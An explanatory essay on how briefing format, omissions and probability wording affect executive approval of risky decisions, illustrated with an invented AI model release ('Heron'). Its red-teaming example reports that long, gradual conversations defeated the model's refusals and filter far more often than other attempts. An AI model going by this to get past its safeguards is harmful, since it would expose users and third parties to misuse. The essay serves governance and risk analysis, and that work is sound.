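# How Briefing Format and Omissions Shape Executive Approval of High-Risk Decisions

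## How does a briefing become an approval?

An executive approval is the consent that a senior person or body gives before an organisation does something consequential, such as launching a rocket, clearing an aircraft to fly, adopting a policy or releasing an AI model. The approver may be a chief executive, a minister, a committee or a board. Approvers rarely examine the evidence themselves. They base their decision on a briefing, which is everything their staff put before them: the paper, the slides, the spoken account and the annexes. Often they read only the summary paper at the front. By then several people have handled the evidence, and most have shortened it. An omission is information relevant to the decision that existed, or could have been obtained, but never reached the approver.

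Psychologists have studied how people judge from incomplete information, courts have ruled on what directors must know before they vote, and accident investigators have reconstructed what information managers had at the time. AI companies now face the same problem. The example below involves one, so a few terms need defining first.

### What an AI company has to approve

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Developers produce one through training runs. Each run is a continuous effort to train a model, and it may need approval both to start and to continue. Internal deployment is the use of a working model by the developer's own staff and systems, and it can start well before any outsider has access. External release is when the model becomes available to customers or the public.

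A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into argument, evidence, objectives and scope. The objective is the demanding part, because developers have to show that the system is safe enough, not just that they followed a standard or ran the best available tests. Scope means the conditions under which the argument holds. For example, a case for a model that only answers questions does not cover the same model once it can run code.

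Approving a training run and approving a release are different decisions, even when they concern the same model. Before a run, the model does not exist yet, so the approver relies on forecasts, results from smaller models and a plan for what staff will do if something looks wrong. At release, people can test the finished model. A release exposes customers and anyone they might harm, while training and internal deployment first expose the company's own systems and whatever those systems connect to.

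That second danger no longer sounds theoretical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that a coming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It had paused some training for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

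Approval to train a model also has to hold up against new evidence each day of the run, so a signature at the start cannot settle whether to continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. Across the industry, testing also continues after the initial approval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Formal rules may still focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases.

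### From test logs to a signature

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron. The company, the model and all the numbers that follow are invented.

Testers spend two weeks trying to make Heron help with an attack on a computer network. The two safeguards are Heron's training to refuse and a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. The testers make 400 attempts, and 12 succeed. Sixty of the attempts are long conversations, in which the tester works up to the request over about an hour, and these account for 9 of the 12 successes. So the safeguards fail about 15% of the time against long conversations and about 1% of the time against other attempts (3 of 340). The raw evidence is 400 transcripts, which almost nobody outside the team will ever open.

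The lead specialist turns the transcripts into a forty-page report. She gives both failure rates and notes that the team ran out of time to test Heron with its code-running tools switched on, which is how many customers will use it. She also records that two of the team's five members want to delay the release until engineers fix the weakness in long conversations. She cuts mostly detail: the transcripts themselves, the attempts that nearly worked, and her own sense of how much skill an attacker would need.

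Her manager has four pages and has to cover Heron's other risks as well. He moves the detailed results to an annex. He drops the line about tools because every specialist report lists limitations and nobody has ever asked him about one. Unlike the lead specialist, he knows that engineers loosened the filter a week after the tests, because it had been blocking legitimate customers. He expects the effect to be small and does not mention the change.

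A vice-president's office then reduces the four pages to one, for the chief executive. The table follows five facts through the three documents.

| What someone in the company knows | Specialist report, 40 pages | Manager's summary, 4 pages | Executive paper, 1 page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 400 attempts succeeded | "12 of 400" | "97% blocked" | "Robust in testing" |
| 9 of 60 long conversations succeeded | "9 of 60" | Annex only | Nothing |
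| Nobody tested Heron with its tools on | One line under limitations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Two of five specialists want a delay | Their names and reasons | "Concerns discussed" | "The safety team supports release" |
| Engineers loosened the filter after the tests | Nothing; the author does not know | Nothing; the author knows | Nothing |

The executive paper ends with "residual risk is low". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are in place, and the approver accepts it by signing. In Heron's case, it includes the chance that a patient attacker gets through in a long conversation. The chief executive cannot learn this from her page, so she is accepting a risk that nobody has described to her.

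She reads the page on her phone on a Friday evening and replies "Approved". This is an out-of-session approval, consent given between scheduled meetings by email, circulated paper, call or signature. The practice is legitimate in itself. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* lets Australian ministers reach collective agreement by correspondence, for instance when all the interested ministers already agree. *Flying minutes*, a guide to the practice in committees, reserves it for exceptional, time-sensitive matters.

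Nobody in this story lied. Most of the cuts have a defence that would sound reasonable in a meeting, and whoever wrote the executive paper may believe every word of it. But the person who makes a cut knows more than the person who reads the result, so the reader is badly placed to check the cut.

Who decides what to leave out of a briefing matters a good deal. At Boeing, according to Safeguard's *When concerns are blocked*, engineers came to report to business managers who cared more about commercial targets than about aircraft safety. After two crashes the company reorganised, and its engineers now report through engineering lines to a chief engineer who answers directly to the chief executive. This takes business managers out of the chain, but somebody still has to summarise what the engineers report.

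### Four kinds of omission

Heron's chief executive lacks four pieces of information, and she lacks each for a different reason.

Gaps in a briefing are hardest to repair at the writing stage when the evidence was never gathered. No one can summarise the test with the tools switched on, because no one ran it. The author can only say so in the summary paper, where the approver can decide whether to wait for the result. The manager's cut was therefore worse than it looked, because it removed the only sign that anything was missing.

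The manager who wrote the briefing knew about the loosened filter and left it out, so an approver could read every page, annexes included, and still not discover it. His motive need not have been bad. He judged that the effect would be small, but that technical judgement was not his to make alone, and by keeping quiet he made it on the chief executive's behalf. Slides from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Transportation Safety Summit* distinguish two failures. Sometimes people do not speak up, as when technicians on the Hubble telescope made changes without clearing them with the engineers. Sometimes people identify a problem but the information goes no further. The second happened in Heron's case, where the engineers reported the problem but the manager did not pass it on.

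When evidence is in an annex but not in the summary, the company can later claim, truthfully, that the approver had it. If the manager's annex, which contained the 15% failure rate, went to the chief executive as an attachment, she received the figure but may not have had a real chance of finding it. Readers tend to judge from what is in front of them without allowing for what is missing, which psychologists call omission neglect, and a confident first page gives them little reason to open an attachment.

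A briefing can also present disagreement as consensus. If it reads "The safety team supports release" when the team split three to two, the approver doesn't learn the minority's reasons or even that anyone objected. An approver who learns that two of five specialists object will usually want to hear from one of them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says that when ministers cannot resolve their differences before Cabinet meets, the sponsoring minister should ensure that the differences are set out clearly enough for colleagues to make an informed decision.

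One kind of omission can become another. If the manager had deleted the annex, the 15% figure would have become evidence that the author knew about and left out. It is still useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies. More testing won't reveal a suppressed objection, and authors can't attach the results of a test that nobody ran, even if a rule requires them to attach everything.

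### Why not send the whole report?

The chief executive could perhaps read all forty pages if this were her only decision, but she has others to make, as do boards. Pantelides (2026), in *Effective board reporting*, puts the average board pack, the set of papers for one meeting, at 220 pages, which would take between seven and 20 hours to read. Anecdotal evidence suggests that directors spend about four hours on it, or little more than a minute a page. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers* describes directors who receive from 300 to more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period.

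Specialist material makes this worse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions a 186-page safeguards report by the AI developer Anthropic. The report would take six to 17 hours to read at the speeds Pantelides assumes for ordinary board papers, and a reader without the technical background would still be unable to tell a convincing test from a weak one. Someone has to select what matters and explain it to the approver, because an approver who refuses all summaries will end up hurriedly skimming the material and making her own.

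Length alone can also do damage. Pantelides quotes a finance chief who calls writing down everything one knows about a subject "saturation bombing". In the survey behind the guidance, 54% of respondents said the key messages in their board packs were buried, and 47% found the packs light on implications. A pack can evidently be too long and still lack what the board needs. Average length has grown by 27% since 2019, but *Board reporting*, Gearing-Bell's account of a conference session on the same research, relays the conclusion that quality has not improved.

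These figures warrant some caution. The research is a joint project of the Chartered Governance Institute and Board Intelligence, a firm that sells board-reporting products, and it draws on people who used the two bodies' own assessment tools. People who use such tools may well have worse papers than average. The survey also records opinions about papers and did not test whether boards with shorter papers approve better proposals.

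A page limit does not solve this problem either. Pantelides recommends an executive summary of no more than a page, but warns that rigid limits on whole papers can keep relevant information from the board when the subject is complex and push material into appendices. That is roughly what happened to Heron's 15%.

In Heron's case, adding one sentence would have fixed the briefing. "The safeguards failed in 9 of 60 long conversations, and two of five specialists want to fix this first" takes up two lines, and the page had room for them. The office chose the wrong information to keep, and it could easily have done the same in a ten-page executive paper.

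Software can now help choose what goes into a briefing. Pantelides suggests that authors use AI to draft executive summaries, as long as they decide themselves what to leave out. One participant in the discussions behind the guidance found AI quite good at identifying gaps in a paper. Such software might have flagged that nobody tested Heron with its tools on, but it could not have detected the loosened filter unless someone had recorded the change where the software could find it.

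### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose Heron goes out on the Monday and nothing bad happens for a year. Was the approval a good one?

DEECA's *Board meetings and decisions guidance note*, advice from an Australian state government department to the public boards it oversees, lists what a board should do before it decides: find out all the relevant information, weigh the relevant facts objectively, consider all the relevant options and understand the full implications. A board can do all of this before anyone knows the outcome. Heron's chief executive did none of it. She did not know the main weakness, and her page offered no option except release, so a quiet year would be a matter of luck.

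A careful decision can also turn out badly. Suppose she had seen the 15% figure, heard from the two objectors, compared a delay with a limited release, and chosen to release Heron to a few hundred vetted customers under close monitoring. One of those customers then finds a method of attack that no tester anywhere had thought of, and does serious harm. It is hard to name anything she should have done differently, given what anyone could have known at the time.

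People inside a company mostly see outcomes, and they learn slowly from them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a blind approval carries a 10% chance of serious misuse and a well-informed one carries 4%. If the releases are independent, five blind approvals in a row will all avoid serious misuse 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and five well-informed approvals will do so 82% of the time. A clean record over five releases is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with well-informed approvals as with blind ones, so it is weak evidence of which process a company has.

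A single approval is better judged by what the approver knew, what she could have learned with reasonable effort, and which options she was given than by its outcome. Outcomes do matter over many approvals. If a company's approvals look thorough but keep ending in accidents, something is wrong with the review process, and managers should not be allowed to dismiss each accident as bad luck. But a company makes few frontier releases, and it cannot responsibly wait for enough accidents to judge its process this way. After a year without accidents, Heron's company will probably judge by outcomes anyway and conclude that a one-page briefing is enough.

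## Why do approvers not notice what a summary leaves out?

A summary that leaves something out can still look complete, as the one Heron's chief executive read did. To notice that the test with the tools switched on was missing, she would have had to think of it herself. Experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that people are bad at thinking of what is missing, even when they know the subject well or know they have heard only part of the story.

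### A car that fails to start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system can fail. The failure goes at the top, the main causes branch out below it, and each branch lists more specific causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that fails to start and tested what happened when they changed it.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions that were each missing three of the named branches. All the students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their page. The researchers warned them that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

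Removing starter motors from a diagram of possible faults does not change how often they fail. People who see the shortened diagram should therefore increase the share they assign to "all other problems" by the amount that people who saw the full diagram assigned to the missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures, along with those for professional mechanics who did the same task.

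| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" expected after pruning | "Other" as people judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students in the top row should have added 39 percentage points to "other", but they added about 6. They assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%.

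A second study repeated this result and also found, more importantly for approvals, that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure less likely overall than people who saw the full tree did. If the same holds for risk papers, an author who lists only three of six hazards makes the whole undertaking look safer.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the points they should have moved, against 16% for the students with the same pruned tree. But they still left more than half of those points unmoved. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 seeing the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

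The expected figures are also uncertain, because they come from other people's estimates with the full tree, not from repair records, and the full tree may itself have distorted those estimates. In the same research, according to Decisions and Designs, Inc.'s *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), splitting a branch in two made people rate it as more important, although adding detail within branches made little difference. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky's *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* describes a more general pattern, in which people usually judge a possibility more likely once someone spells out its components. So the car experiment shows that the estimates depended heavily on the choice of branches, which the author makes in a briefing, but it cannot establish whose estimates were right.

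### Where do the missing causes go?

Researchers have disagreed about why "other" stays so small. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Readers think of examples more easily when their branch is on the page than when it has been deleted. The credibility explanation is that readers may assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important, in which case assigning a small share to "other" is a reasonable inference from a misleading page. The ambiguity explanation is that the categories are loosely defined. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor might put it under "battery" once its own branch has been deleted, so the problem would be recategorized rather than forgotten.

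These explanations have different consequences for an approver. If the problem is availability, she needs someone to remind her of what is missing. If it is credibility, she will miss the most in summaries by the writers she trusts most. If it is mainly ambiguity, the experiment exaggerates how much people overlook. Russo and Kolzow tried to separate the three by varying how credible the cover story was and by separately observing which causes people could think of.

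Ambiguity about where causes belong does not easily explain the second car study. Putting a cause under the wrong heading would change the headings' shares but not the total, yet people who saw pruned trees also gave a lower total. Credibility could still explain the result, because a trusting reader might infer from a short list that cars have few ways to fail.

A simpler reason may also be that approvers stop looking once they have an adequate-looking account of a model's risks. Decisions and Designs, Inc. describes experiments by Shaklee and Fischhoff in which people explaining past events searched for causes until they had a plausible explanation, then treated other possible causes as superfluous. Judging a future risk is a somewhat different task from explaining a past event.

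### Hearing one side and knowing it

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) told people that they had only half the arguments, so any failure to allow for the missing half could not be blamed on misplaced trust.

The participants were students who read about legal disputes. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a store manager had him handcuffed in a quarrel over where he could talk to employees. He argued that the store had let him talk to employees on the shop floor for three years. The store argued that the union contract allowed the manager to insist on a back room. Some students read the background and one side's arguments. Others, whom the researchers called jurors, read both sides and voted. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff.

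The researchers made it about as easy as they could for readers who saw only one side's arguments to allow for the missing side. They told these readers repeatedly that the jurors had heard both sides. Neither side's arguments added facts to the background, and a reader could have guessed most of the arguments.

Students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. The jurors predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on videotape for two of the six disputes, the averages were 12.6 for students who heard only the plaintiff's side, 7.7 for those who heard only the defendant's side, and 9.9 for the jurors.

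Each student also gave a range meant to contain the true number of votes 90% of the time. People with less information should give wider ranges, but the students who got only one side gave narrower ranges than the jurors in both versions, 10.4 votes against 11.1 in writing and 7.9 against 8.6 on video. These differences are small, and a range of ten votes out of twenty does not show great confidence.

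The evidence that one-sided readers were less accurate is weaker. In the written version, predictions by people who read only the plaintiff's side missed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the jurors, but people who read only the defendant's side were as accurate as the jurors. That was partly luck, because the jurors overestimated the plaintiff's support and reading only the defendant's side pushed people towards the right answer. In the video version, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

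Brenner and colleagues attribute the confidence to coherence. People who hear only one side get a consistent story, and they feel surer of it than they would of two conflicting ones. "The safety team supports release" is consistent in this way. If the chief executive had heard from the two specialists who wanted a delay, she would have known more but probably felt less certain.

The bias was largest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments, and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. A one-sided briefing therefore does the most damage when the decision is close and little when the answer is obvious.

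### What makes people notice a gap?

In another experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the students, before they made their predictions, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the difference between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so they had apparently just not thought about it much until asked, rather than dismissed it.

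Most of them also understood the principle. When the researchers asked how seeing both sides would affect their confidence, 60% expected to be more confident and only 25% expected to be less confident. The people in the earlier experiments who saw both sides had been slightly less confident.

General warnings seem to help less than a specific question. The researchers had reminded readers who saw only one side, at every case, that the jurors knew more, but the bias persisted. Decisions and Designs, Inc. describes a failed attempt to improve people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur by first explaining how memorable events distort such judgments. In other experiments, people listed every example they could remember before estimating the size of a category, which helped on one task and made no difference on another. The report warns that where listing does not help, it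 may make people more confident but no more accurate.

A training course on omission neglect would therefore probably not help Heron's chief executive much. It might help to add a line to the approval form asking how strong she expects the case against release to be. But the question helped students with arguments they could have worked out from facts they already had. It might lead her to suspect that somebody wanted a delay, but she would never discover from it that engineers had loosened the filter after the tests.

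People sometimes notice missing information without help and rate an option lower because of it. Brenner and colleagues cite studies in which people judged options with several attributes, some of them missing, and seemed to assume that the missing values were below average. They may have noticed the gaps because they knew which attributes to expect, whereas an approver with one proposal and no standard list of contents has nothing to compare it with.

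Attending only to what is on the page does not always favour the proposal. Brown University (2011) reported on experiments by Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes rated it as less likely than people given none. One question mentioned a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. The small credit plausibly drew attention away from the other reasons to buy one. If so, an honest author who names one modest safeguard could make a model look less safe than an author who names none.

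### Should an approver treat silence as bad news?

In economic theory, the solution is for the approver to assume the worst about whatever a summary leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in separate 1981 papers. Suppose a safety review gives a model a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The summary writer knows the grade and wants the approver to think it is high. He can disclose it or stay silent, but he cannot lie, and the approver knows all this.

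1. If every author stayed silent, the approver would estimate the grade at 3, the average. An author with a 4 or a 5 does better by disclosing it.
2. Silence now means a 1, a 2 or a 3, which average 2. An author with a 3 does better by disclosing it.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5. An author with a 2 does better by disclosing it.
4. Only authors with a 1 have no reason to speak, so the approver can take silence to mean a 1.

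Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, omissions would do no harm, because approvers would see through all of them and authors would gain nothing by leaving information out.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a laboratory game. A sender had private information, and a receiver had to act without it unless the sender disclosed it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback.

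A trusting approver encourages authors to hide low grades. If she takes silence to mean a 2.5, authors with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent. Their true average is 1.5, so she overestimates by a full grade. If she takes silence to mean a 1.5, only authors with a 1 will stay silent, and she overestimates by half a grade. Being more sceptical improves her estimates and gets more authors to disclose.

This dependence on feedback puts approvers at a disadvantage. Receivers in a laboratory can play many rounds and learn what silence usually means, but an approver of frontier models makes few such decisions and may never find out what a particular paper left out.

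The theory also assumes that the approver knows the information exists. Heron's chief executive had no idea there was a change to the filter, so its omission could not make her suspicious. Writers also often have innocent reasons for leaving things out. A one-page paper omits nearly everything, so an approver needs to know which omissions to worry about, because she would never approve anything if she assumed the worst about all of them.

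### Three passes out of how many?

Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model. An acceptable model passes each test with probability 0.9, an unacceptable one with probability 0.5, and the results are independent. Before seeing any results, the approver thinks the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. The briefing she receives lists three passes.

If those were the only tests anyone ran, an acceptable model would pass all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. By Bayes' rule, with equal starting odds, the probability that the model is acceptable is

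0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85.

Now suppose the author always runs ten tests and lists three passes whenever at least three exist. The approver learns only that the model passed three or more. An acceptable model does that almost every time (the chance of failing to is about 0.0000004). An unacceptable model gets fewer than three passes in only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of results, so it gets at least three with probability 1 − 56/1,024 ≈ 0.945. The probability that the model is acceptable is now

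1 / (1 + 0.945) ≈ 0.51.

The approver started at 50%, so the paper has given her almost no evidence, though its wording may be identical to the honest version's. Even suspecting that the author selected the results should lower her confidence. If she thinks he is as likely to have picked three passes from ten tests as to have run only three, her probability should be about 62%.

With all ten results, she can do much better.

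| What the approver learns | Probability that the model is acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Three passes, and nobody ran any other tests | 85% |
| Three passes, which the author picked from ten tests | 51% |
| 9 passes out of 10 | 98% |
| 8 passes out of 10 | 82% |
| 7 passes out of 10 | 33% |
| 3 passes out of 10 | Less than 0.01% |

An author who reports only passes could send the same three-pass paper in any of the last four cases. On these assumptions, a model that passes seven out of ten tests is more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable. Real tests overlap and differ in importance, so nobody should use these percentages for an actual release. The effect of selection doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It also doesn't require bad intent, as the flights missing from the Challenger data show.

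So the paper should always state how many tests the company ran, including any that staff abandoned or repeated. From the count, the approver learns that seven other results exist, though not how those tests went. She can then ask for the results and treat a refusal as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom recommend. Heron's lead specialist gave the count, but her manager left it out of the summary.

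## How do wording, numbers and layout change what gets approved?

Even when a briefing omits nothing, its wording can change the decision. An author who calls a risk "unlikely" could instead have written "35%", and Heron's "97% blocked" could have read "12 attacks succeeded". Researchers have tested several of these choices on officials, mostly in national security, development aid and local government, and some of the differences are large.

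### A rescue mission in words and in numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked 407 national security officials attending two advanced military education programmes to judge risky proposals. Most (62%) were US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The researchers randomly assigned each official to read the risks either in words or as percentages.

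In one proposal, ISIS is holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria, and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. The table shows what officials read in the middling version. Its last column gives the percentage people usually mean by each word, according to averages by Mosteller and Youtz that Friedman and colleagues quote.

| Judgement | In words | In numbers | Usual reading of the word |
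| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If they are, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

The officials rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information on separate seven-point scales. One group of 199 saw only this version. Those who read words leaned clearly towards the raid, with average support of 5.33 for the raid and 3.14 for waiting. Those who read numbers were close to undecided, with averages of 4.52 and 4.11.

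The other 208 officials also judged a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, in versions that ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. Numbers again lowered support for the raid in the moderate hostage scenario, by 0.92 points. They made little difference elsewhere, and the average fall across all the scenarios, 0.10 points, could easily be due to chance. The fall was clearer among 1,458 members of the public, at 0.45 points. The evidence that numbers reduce officials' support therefore comes mostly from one scenario, though the effect appeared in two separate groups of officials.

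Friedman and colleagues do not establish why numbers made people more cautious. It may be because people can multiply them. The chance that the hostages are there and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, about the same as a coin toss, which is hard to see from "likely" and "very likely".

The table also suggests that part of the effect may have come from a mismatch between the official and everyday meanings of the words. The official scale divided the range from 0 to 100% into seven equal bands, and the researchers took roughly the middle of each, so "unlikely" became 35%. Most people take "unlikely" to mean a much smaller chance, so officials who read words may have pictured half the risk to civilians and somewhat better odds of success. Approvers could misread risk in the same way, because their risk papers use the same words.

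### What does "likely" mean?

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research, concludes that each person uses probability words such as "likely" fairly consistently, but that people differ a lot from one another. It gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* is more critical of these words, citing studies in which the ranges people gave for different words overlapped heavily and people sometimes even ranked the words in the wrong order. In those studies, people also read high probabilities as lower than the author meant and low probabilities as higher. Mosteller and Youtz's averages are 86% for "almost certain" and 85% for "very likely", so the two phrases convey almost the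 same probability.

The best-known case in which such wording misled a decision-maker is the invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) collects what people later said they had understood by this. David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, said it meant odds of about three in ten. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled knowing that the Chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work. But the head of the Marine Corps said the plan should have accomplished the mission, and the CIA quoted the phrase in support of the invasion. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

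These are all recollections from after the invasion failed, when everyone had reason to remember having doubts. Gray gave his figure in an interview about fifteen years later. But the CIA used the phrase before the invasion.

In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the Chiefs described the arrangements for supplying the force as "marginal at best". They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and admitted that they knew about the exiles' fighting quality only at second or third hand. These points appear in a list of 17 conclusions, the last of which contains the phrase "fair chance". An annex adds that the landing force had received no amphibious training and was not due to receive any, but the conclusions at the front say only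 that the landing should succeed even if it met light opposition. The CIA later moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, so the "fair chance" assessment did not describe the plan that Kennedy approved.

Writing "30%" would have removed the ambiguity but might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara later said he had still thought the invasion was the best opportunity the United States would get.

Organisations often try to get readers to interpret probability words alike by using a glossary that assigns a range to each word. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built a glossary from the meanings people already give the words. Readers understood it better than the scales used by climate scientists and by US and British intelligence. But readers also have to look at the glossary. In *Verbal probabilities*,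 Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tried putting the numbers in an accompanying table, in pop-up notes and in the text itself. Only numbers in the text reliably made people's readings more alike, even though the table was easy to reach. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an online test with 1,202 people, in which agreement was better when readers saw numeric ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone.

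A briefing paper should put the numerical range next to the word wherever the judgement appears, as in "unlikely (20–35%)", because an approver who reads only page one won't see a definition on page 38.

### Do numbers give false precision?

In the hostage experiment, percentages made participants less ready to act and more interested in further evidence. Many analysts dislike the advice to use percentages because "30%" sounds as if somebody had calculated it. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq used words instead, to avoid implying more rigour than was intended. If percentages did give approvers that impression, they should have had the opposite effect in the experiment.

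But in both versions of that scenario, officials were told that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. A percentage in a risk paper without that warning could still mislead people, but the experiment did not test this.

Asking officials to state probabilities as numbers can make their judgments less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the larger group of officials, and another sample of the public, to judge 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered with percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. The researchers scored accuracy by the squared difference between each probability and the truth, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words, because they too often gave answers close to 0 or 100%.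 This gap shrank to 6% and 8% under two other ways of converting the words into numbers. The weakest judges accounted for most of it. Among those who scored better than the median, using percentages made no significant difference.

An approver is therefore probably better off with numbers, if the briefing's author knows how to produce them. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. A good forecaster's precision is also worth keeping. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the coarser categories that common phrases imply, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

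Numbers can also confuse a meeting when several people offer different ones. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at anything from 30% to 95%, and nobody knew how to reconcile the figures. Obama reportedly said the debate gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". The disagreement was real, though, and he might never have learned of it if every adviser had said "probably". He seems to have lacked an explanation of why the estimates differed, such as which advisers trusted which evidence.

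### How officials read uncertain evidence

When a number comes from a test, the author also has to say how far to trust it. Heron's 15% failure rate came from only 60 long conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26% (the 95% confidence interval). An approver who ignores this range will give a result from 60 conversations as much weight as one from 6,000.

Vivalt and Coville looked for this mistake among 400 people in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly mid-level government staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Each participant estimated how much a hypothetical aid programme would raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. They then saw two new study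 results, with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and estimated again.

Participants adjusted too little for the width of the intervals, but the evidence is noisy, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. There was better evidence that they gave more weight to good news, since a result above their expectations changed their views more than one equally far below. Policymakers also began with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes.

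Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect someone who reads six studies. That person would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, while a reader who weighed the evidence correctly would expect 4.1. The more serious error is overconfidence. The person would expect the true effect to fall within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should be 3.2 points wide.

When the same people had to divide up money, they did react to uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville told them that one randomly chosen participant's choices would decide how a small real fund was spent. Those who saw wide intervals for cash-transfer programmes gave these programmes 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave further research 5.7 points more. Perhaps having the option to "find out more" makes people attend to how much they don't know. An approval form that offers only yes and no would lose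 that effect.

People also responded better to precision when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent interval. This favours writing "9 of 60 long conversations" over "15%, with an interval of 8% to 26%".

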